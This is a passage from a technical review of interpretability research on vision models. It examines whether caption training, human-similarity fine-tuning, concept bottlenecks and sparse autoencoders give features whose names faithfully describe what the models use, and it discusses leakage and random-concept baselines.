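Class labels are themselves a small, fixed vocabulary, since the people who chose the classes mostly picked categories they already had words for. A label-supervised model led in the human tests, which suggests that a limited vocabulary can help at least as much as captions, although those tests used features that were important for the same classes.

In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) compared captions and labels more directly. They took two copies of a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet. One copy learned to classify photographs of 200 bird species. The other learned to give a mostly frozen language model the information it needed to write captions that described the birds but left out their species and the background. Both copies then learned to classify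 the species, reaching accuracies of 85.7% and 84.7%.

The researchers then made saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of a picture influenced a prediction. With one method, 68.5% of the weight was on the background for the copy trained only on labels, and 61.4% for the copy trained on captions first. With another method, the figures were 61.2% and 56.4%. The caption-trained copy also gave slightly more weight to parts such as the beak and wings.

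This could reflect what the captions mentioned. But Kibria and Lafond found a similar shift away from the background for photographs of cats and dogs, whose captions also described the surroundings. A bigger problem is that one copy was trained to classify in both stages and the other only in the second, so some of the difference may come from the extra training. With a larger network, one method showed almost no difference, at 68.7% and 68.0%. The study also used only saliency maps, so it can't establish whether people would find the caption-trained copy easier to understand.

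An older method measures how well human labels describe the groups that a model forms by itself. In *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) divided ImageNet photographs into 1,000 clusters according to their embeddings. They then trained a linear model to predict a photograph's cluster from labels for its objects, scene, materials and textures. This reverses an ordinary probe, which predicts a label from the embedding.

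The score measures how much the labels reduce uncertainty about the cluster:

$$I(C;Y)=H(C)-H(C\mid Y)$$

Here C is the cluster, Y is the set of labels, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a space has four equally common clusters of red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, the uncertainty about which cluster an item belongs to is 2 bits. Labels for both colour and shape remove all of it, so the score is 2 bits. Labels for shape alone leave two possible clusters, so the score is 1 bit. A model can therefore score for grouping red squares together even if no single direction in its space represents red.

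On a scale where 100 means the labels predict the clusters perfectly, a label-supervised vision transformer scored 94.4, DINO 81.5 and another self-supervised model, MoCo-v3, 79.1. But the labels included the 1,000 ImageNet classes that the supervised model had learned to separate, so its high score may show only that it had learned them well. The comparison included no caption-trained models.

The differences among self-supervised models are more informative. With ImageNet's labels alone, the early model MoCo-v1 scored 47.7 and the later MoCo-v3 scored 67.7. Adding scene labels raised MoCo-v1's score by 2.9 points but MoCo-v3's by only 0.3. MoCo-v3's clusters were much more like ImageNet's classes, even though its training didn't use those classes. The choice of photographs may have helped, because people had collected them to illustrate the classes.

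Even single numbers in a self-supervised embedding can be related to human categories. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested whether any one number could detect broad ImageNet categories such as cats, birds or furniture. At least one number reached an AUROC of 0.70, a fairly low threshold, for 9 of 12 categories in DINOv2 and 11 of 12 in a label-supervised model. Some of these scores could be luck, since each is the best of several hundred numbers. Still, the label-supervised model usually had more numbers above the threshold, such as 107 for primates compared with 30 in DINOv2. This fits the idea that labels strengthen human categories more than they create them.

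### Human judgements without words

People can also guide a model without captions or class names. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) tested a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's judgements of which pictures looked alike. This training moved the pictures' embeddings closer together or further apart to match the judgements. The study used the same pointing task as the larger comparison of six models and analysed responses from 119 people.

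| | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | Human-aligned DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pointing score | 71.2 | 78.1 | 86.8 |
| Agreement with human similarity judgements | 86.8% | 87.8% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 84.0% | 83.9% | 77.0% |

The aligned model scored significantly higher than DINOv2 and DINOv3, while the seven-point difference between those two was not significant. The aligned model also scored about the same as the best label-supervised model in the larger comparison. Because it started as DINOv2, comparing it with DINOv2 is cleaner than comparing CLIP with DINOv2, which have different training data and methods. The result is good evidence that features can become much easier to locate without training on language.

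This is compatible with the finding that agreement about fine visual similarity didn't predict pointing scores across the six models. Those models hardly differed in how often they agreed with people, so they couldn't show what would happen at 95.5%. It is also possible that the agreement didn't matter and the fine-tuning helped by changing something else.

Locality is the most likely explanation, and it was also associated with higher scores in the larger comparison. Colin and colleagues observed that the aligned features responded in smaller areas, depended less on the rest of the picture and looked visually simpler. Accuracy on ImageNet also fell by seven percentage points, so part of the gain in readability may come from representing less. The study covers only one aligned model and didn't ask people to name its features, so we don't know whether the features would also be easier to describe.

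### Why a model that resembles human vision can still be hard to inspect

Several studies have found that CLIP's embeddings resemble activity in the human visual system more closely than the embeddings of models trained without language do. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, compared CLIP with a label-supervised network and the self-supervised MoCo, all with the same network design. They measured which objects each model represented as similar and compared this with patterns of brain activity in people looking at those objects. In four sets of brain scans, CLIP explained some of the variation that neither other model explained.

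Chen and colleagues also studied 33 people who had had a stroke. CLIP's match with the visual area tended to be weaker in patients with more damage to the connection between that area and a language area on the left side of the brain, while MoCo's match tended to be stronger. This suggests that CLIP's resemblance to human vision is related to language. But when they compared a CLIP model with a self-supervised model trained on the same 15 million images, CLIP's advantage in healthy people remained in only two of the four sets of scans. The link with damage in the patients persisted.

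This method compares how similar objects are but doesn't show why they are similar. A model might place a hammer near a hand because texts mention them together, because people hold hammers in their hands, or because photographs often show both. Chen and colleagues raise this problem themselves and describe the representations learned by such networks as a "black box". To inspect a model, a person needs to know which of these relationships its features represent.

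Even a perfect copy of human vision might not be easy to inspect, because people can observe little of how their own vision works. They can recognise a friend's face immediately without being able to say which features they relied on.

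## Do the words attached to an embedding say what the model uses?

A plausible label can misdescribe what a model uses. For example, a bird classifier might have a score labelled "curved beak" that tracks brown plumage instead. If most of the brown birds in the photographs also have curved beaks, the label will look right on nearly every picture.

Researchers can test a name by replacing its words with random ones. If the system works just as well, its success is no evidence that the original words describe what it uses. Researchers can also change the named thing, in the model or in the picture, and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the name. Stevens and colleagues did this when they suppressed DINOv2's sand feature. A third test is to compare a score with annotations that people made independently of the model. If colour and beak shape usually went together, the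 "curved beak" score would do well on this comparison even if it tracked colour, but editing only the beak would reveal the mistake.

### How CLIP supplies named scores

Concept bottleneck models are meant to make names matter by design, because the classifier has to decide from the named scores alone. Early versions needed people to mark the concepts in every training picture. CLIP made this unnecessary, as Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, explain. A method called LaBo keeps both of CLIP's encoders frozen, compares each picture with a long list of phrases, and learns only how much each phrase should count towards each class. If z is the picture's embedding and $t_i$ the vector of the i-th phrase, the score for class c is

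$$y_c=\sum_i \alpha_{ci}\,(t_i\cdot z)$$

where the weights $\alpha_{ci}$ are the only part that training adjusts. Label-free concept bottleneck models extend the idea to other vision networks by learning a map from the network's embeddings to scores that imitate CLIP's.

Tan and colleagues' own method, OpenCBM, lets the user choose the phrases after training. They train an image network to place its embeddings near CLIP's, along with an ordinary classifier that has one weight vector $v_c$ per class. They then rewrite each weight vector in terms of the user's phrases:

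$$v_c=\sum_i \alpha_{ci}\,t_i+R_c$$

The remainder $R_c$ is the part of the decision that the phrases can't express, similar to what SpLiCE leaves over when it rewrites an image as words. Tan and colleagues can search a larger vocabulary for words that reduce $R_c$. But they point out that endless combinations of vectors would reconstruct it equally well, so a good fit doesn't show that the words are the right ones.

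Named scores can also carry unnamed information, because each score is a number rather than a yes or no. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that 90% of CLIP's concept scores for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, lie between 0.11 and 0.19. Bottleneck models often rescale the scores before using them, so a difference of 0.01 that means nothing to a reader can still affect the decision. Researchers call it leakage when a classifier can get more information about the class from a score than the score's name implies.

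### What random concepts can recover

With enough concepts, leakage can be complete. Let d be the number of dimensions of the embedding, and let W be a matrix whose k rows are the concept vectors, so that the scores are s = Wz. If at least d of the concept vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, the scores determine the embedding exactly:

$$z=(W^{\top}W)^{-1}W^{\top}s$$

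Any linear classifier on the embedding can therefore be rewritten as one on the scores with identical output. This holds regardless of what the concept vectors mean.

Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and z₁ records how curved a bird's beak is. If the two concepts are "teapot", with the vector (1, 1), and "Tuesday", with the vector (1, −1), their scores are z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The average of these scores is z₁, so a classifier can recover the beak's curvature exactly from them, although its explanation would consist of the words "teapot" and "Tuesday".

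Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out what happens with fewer concepts. They draw the concept vectors at random and ask how well a classifier on the scores can imitate a given classifier on the embedding, with weights w. The average squared error satisfies

$$E(k)\le\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{for } k<d,\qquad E(k)=0\quad\text{for } k\ge d$$

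where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the embeddings in the direction in which they vary most. Half as many random concepts as dimensions already halve the bound. LaBo is far beyond the point where it reaches zero, since Tan and colleagues put its list at about 10,000 phrases for 200 classes, while CLIP's embeddings have roughly a thousand numbers at most.

The embeddings of real phrases overlap more than random vectors do, so recovering a detail may take large weights of opposite signs, which also magnify noise. The argument shows that a bottleneck's accuracy is very weak evidence that its concept names are right, whether the embedding comes from CLIP or from DINO, but it doesn't show that any of those names are wrong.

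### Random words in the prompt

Random words can also work as well as meaningful ones when there is no classifier to train. CLIP often classifies pictures more accurately if each class name comes with a description, such as "a waffle, which has a round shape". An earlier method had the language model GPT-3 write several descriptions per class and averaged the picture's similarity to them. The individual similarities also seemed to explain the decision, for example that a picture was classified as a waffle because it matched "a round shape" and "a grid pattern".

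In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) kept each class name but replaced its descriptions with random words ("foot loud") or random characters. They used 30 of these per class and repeated the experiment with seven random seeds. The table gives one CLIP model's average accuracy on eight image datasets.

| Added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% |
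| GPT-3's descriptions | 58.6% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% |
| GPT-3's descriptions with their words shuffled | 57.6% |
| The descriptions of another class | 55.0% |
| A broad category, such as "food", where one applied | 59.0% |
| Category, descriptions and random additions together | 60.2% |

Roth and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from averaging many versions of the prompt, which gives a steadier estimate of where the class lies. When they used only the best-matching description instead of the average, accuracy across eleven image datasets fell from 56.1% to 54.7%, slightly below the 55.0% CLIP scored without descriptions. If CLIP had been recognising the described details, picking the best match should have helped.

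The words do have some effect on CLIP. The broad categories helped because they clarify which meaning of an ambiguous name applies, and descriptions of another class lowered accuracy. But most of that drop came from a few datasets, such as satellite images, where accuracy fell from 43.3% to 33.6%. For 200 species of birds, accuracy was 52.5% whether CLIP was given the right descriptions or those of another species. Someone who took "has a hooked bill" as the reason for a decision would have been relying on a plausible description that made no measurable difference to accuracy.

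### Fewer concepts, tied to places in the picture

Srivastava and colleagues compared concept bottlenecks with a random baseline, in which the weights that produce the concept scores are random and fixed, and only the final classifier is trained. On CIFAR-10, this baseline came close to the best achievable accuracy when it had enough scores per class. They also cite earlier work in which randomly selected phrases approached the accuracy of carefully selected ones as the list grew.

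Their first remedy is to limit the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of scores with a non-zero weight per class. With a limit of five, a person can read all the reasons for a decision, and random scores should lose most of their advantage.

The other remedy is to tie each concept to a region of a picture. A language model proposes concepts for every class, and Grounding DINO, an object detector unrelated to the self-supervised DINO, draws a box around each one it finds in the training pictures. Concepts that never get a box, such as "loud music", are dropped. The boxes provide the yes-or-no labels for training the concept scores. Srivastava and colleagues call the resulting model VLG-CBM. The table shows its accuracy with five effective concepts per class.

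| Image network and pictures | Random scores | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CLIP, birds | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| ResNet-18, birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The limit works as intended in most rows, where random scores do much worse than named ones. The exception is the last row, which tests an ordinary vision network on birds. There, five random scores per class beat five named ones by 15 percentage points. Each class had its own five, chosen from 512 random scores, and the network's embeddings may already have separated the species so well that almost any few directions were enough. Limiting the number of concepts therefore reduces leakage but doesn't rule it out.

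Srivastava and colleagues also tested the common practice of showing users only the five most important concepts. For models trained on birds, they deleted all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of the label-free model's decisions and 81% of LaBo's, so the five displayed concepts were often not enough to produce the decision they were supposed to explain. The deletion changed only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's decisions, as expected, because that model already used about five concepts per class.

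Grounding has a weakness too, because the detector looks only for concepts on the list for the picture's class. If a bird has a spotted breast but its species' list doesn't include "spotted breast", the concept counts as absent, so the labels contain information about the species.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined the problem on CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs that researchers usually use to test these models. For each photograph, one crowd worker marked which of 312 attributes the bird showed. Most researchers use a simplified version with 112 attributes, in which every photograph of a species gets the same labels by majority vote, including labels for the tail when the tail is out of the frame.

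The two sets of labels agree in only about 82% of cases. A model that scores much higher than this on the simplified labels must be predicting some attributes that nobody could see in the picture. It could get a perfect score by recognising the species and predicting the attributes listed for it, without detecting each one in the picture.

Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on the crowd workers' annotations alone, without images. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. Some of the difference is legitimate, because the annotations contain mistakes and yes-or-no labels lose shades of colour. But much of it comes from information elsewhere in the image. When the researchers restricted a network so that each feature depended on one small patch of the image, the accuracy of a classifier using the concept scores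 fell from 72% to 43%.

Restricting the network to patches did not make its scores depend on the parts they were named after. With the simplified labels, scores for the body, wings and tail often responded to the head instead. The researchers also tested a concept embedding model, which passes the classifier a vector for each concept as well as a score. Its scores barely changed when the researchers covered the relevant part of the bird.

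These experiments used networks other than CLIP, but Saralajew and colleagues cite a similar result for label-free models, whose scores kept 87% to 90% of their value when the concept's region was deleted. How bad this is depends on the range of the scores. CLIP's range is narrow, so a fall from 0.19 to about 0.165 (87% of 0.19) would cover nearly a third of the distance between high and low scores on CIFAR-10.

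An unfaithful score also makes corrections unreliable. If the "curved beak" score actually tracks the species, the classifier has learned to treat it as evidence of species. A person who changes the score to match the beak they see then unintentionally changes the classifier's evidence about the species.

Leakage is hard to measure directly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training one classifier on the true concept labels and another on the predicted scores, starting with the concepts least related to the task, and counting any advantage for the predicted scores as leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses a related measure, the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the class compared with its true value. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 and a model called ECBM scored 0.002. But ECBM predicts the class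 from the image, not from its concepts, so its concept scores could be free of leakage and still not explain its predictions.

Some researchers consider leakage useful when the list of concepts is incomplete, and Saralajew and colleagues agree that it isn't always a defect. That seems reasonable for a user who only wants the right species, but a user who wants to know why the model chose it won't find the leaked information in the words.

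### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

The names people give to the features of sparse autoencoders need the same scrutiny. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether the features themselves are real. They built artificial embeddings of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, with about 20 active at a time. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

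They then trained autoencoders on the activations of two language models and compared them with versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on a test of how well a language model could explain the features, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of changing specific facts by editing features, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

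The most successful random version was only partly random, though, because its directions could move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. That is enough for a direction to reach a similarity of 0.6 with something originally at right angles to it. In one set of results, directions that could not move at all explained only 27% to 43% of the variation, compared with 81% after full training. But the best single feature from these frozen sets identified concepts 69% to 71% of the time, compared with 77% after full training. High scores on these tests are therefore poor evidence that training found meaningful features.

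Korznikov and colleagues also compared random and trained features from four layers of CLIP, but they didn't include a self-supervised image model. Their results are a reason to doubt scores for either kind of encoder, but aren't evidence for one kind over the other.

### Checking features against annotations and edited pictures

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings of birds and everyday scenes. The researchers looked for the features that best matched each human annotation. Up to three features could jointly match a concept, so for a striped belly, one might respond to stripes and another to the belly. Larger dictionaries match more annotations by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

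A match of this kind can still be a coincidence. One feature matched the annotation "sports ball", but the four pictures it responded to most strongly were all about tennis, and one of them showed no ball. Another matched "orange upperparts" but responded to birds with orange underparts.

To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. A bird's breast changes from plain to spotted, or an umbrella disappears from a street. After checking, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. They then measured how often the matched features switched on or off:

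$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the change in how often the features for the added attribute are active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same change for the removed attribute. Suppose the features for "spotted" are active in 10% of the original pictures and 60% of the edited ones, while those for "plain" drop from 80% to 50%. The score is 0.5 − (−0.3), or 0.8. If the features responded only to the species or the background, both changes would be close to zero.

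This score dropped to nearly zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, as it should. Two established measures of whether a feature represents a single thing often did not distinguish trained features from random ones. The untrained autoencoder also scored higher than the trained ones on a third measure, which tracks how well the arrangement of the embeddings is preserved.

Neither encoder was clearly better. On birds, two types of autoencoder matched the annotations slightly better with DINOv2 and two did better with CLIP, while on everyday scenes the results were similar. As the dictionaries grew, CLIP's features often matched more annotations but responded less reliably to the edits. This happened less with DINOv2's features. The comparison may have favoured CLIP, because the researchers used a large CLIP network and the small version of DINOv2.

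The matched features always did worse than linear probes trained on the annotations, so the embeddings contained more information about these concepts than the autoencoders isolated. The features weren't perfectly selective either. When an edit should have left an attribute alone, the feature matched to that attribute still switched on or off in 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds, although the image generator may have caused some of this by changing more than the edit specified.

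### Are the features sparse, separate and readable?

Autoencoders rest on the assumption that an embedding is a sum of a few directions, that these directions are nearly at right angles, and that each stands for something people understand. Chiaburu and colleagues tested these properties together in 27 combinations of encoder, autoencoder and image set. Every autoencoder rebuilt at least 89% of the variation in the embeddings. But when a language model explained a feature and then predicted the feature's responses from that explanation, the average correlation between the predicted and real responses never exceeded 0.43.

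The first two properties did not occur together either. The standard autoencoders had the most clearly separated directions, but they were not sparse, since about half of their features were active at once. The type that picks features one at a time used only 0.8% of them, but its dictionaries contained nearly identical directions. When directions are nearly identical, the choice between their features, and therefore which name appears, can be close to arbitrary.

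The correlation, averaged over all nine settings for each encoder, was 0.26 for DINOv2, 0.23 for the caption-trained SigLIP and 0.19 for a label-supervised transformer, although the order changed with the type of autoencoder. The differences are small and the scoring method is indirect, but the results don't support the idea that captions make features easier to name faithfully.

### Comparing chosen concepts with discovered ones

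A bottleneck starts from concepts that people chose, and a sparse autoencoder looks for its own. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, treat both as sets of directions in the same embedding space. Both kinds of model combine their directions with weights that are never negative, so the vectors they can build form a cone:

$$\mathcal{C}_D=\{\alpha_1 d_1+\dots+\alpha_m d_m : \alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m\ge 0\}$$

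If an autoencoder has found the concepts people care about, its cone should contain the bottleneck's directions, and a few of its features should be enough to build each direction.

Suppose an autoencoder in two dimensions has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. A human concept at (0.6, 0.8) lies inside the cone, but one at (−0.6, 0.8) lies outside it. The closest the autoencoder can get to the second concept is (0, 0.8), which accounts for 64% of the concept's squared length. Rocchi and colleagues call this share "coverage".

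Coverage alone is misleading. Adding the direction (−1, −1) to the example extends the cone to the whole plane, so coverage becomes perfect regardless of what the directions mean. Coverage was also misleading in the experiments with ResNet-50, a vision transformer and DINOv2, where untrained autoencoders covered 65% to 91% of the human concepts and trained ones with the same design covered only 1% to 25%.

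The researchers therefore added other measures, including how well a linear map can predict the bottleneck's concept scores from the autoencoder's features. On ImageNet, trained features explained 71% to 77% of the variation in those scores, and random features explained 20% to 32%. The gap was much smaller on birds, where trained features explained 81% to 96% and random features 71% to 85%. The counting argument is a likely reason, since a large set of random features can preserve most of what an embedding contains.

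A more direct measure is whether individual features match individual concepts, both in direction and in the pictures that activate them. For DINOv2 on ImageNet, the average correlation was 0.35 with training and 0.16 without. On birds, the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.10. Rocchi and colleagues didn't test a caption-trained encoder, so we can't yet tell from the cones whether CLIP's features lie closer to the concepts people choose.

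The human concepts used for comparison aren't fully reliable either. Rocchi and colleagues call them a partial reference because people's lists of concepts are biased and incomplete. Their main reference was a bottleneck that learns its concepts and classes together. Saralajew and colleagues found that this kind of training puts more information about the species into the concept scores, so an autoencoder feature that lines up with "curved beak" in such a model might also be responding to the species.
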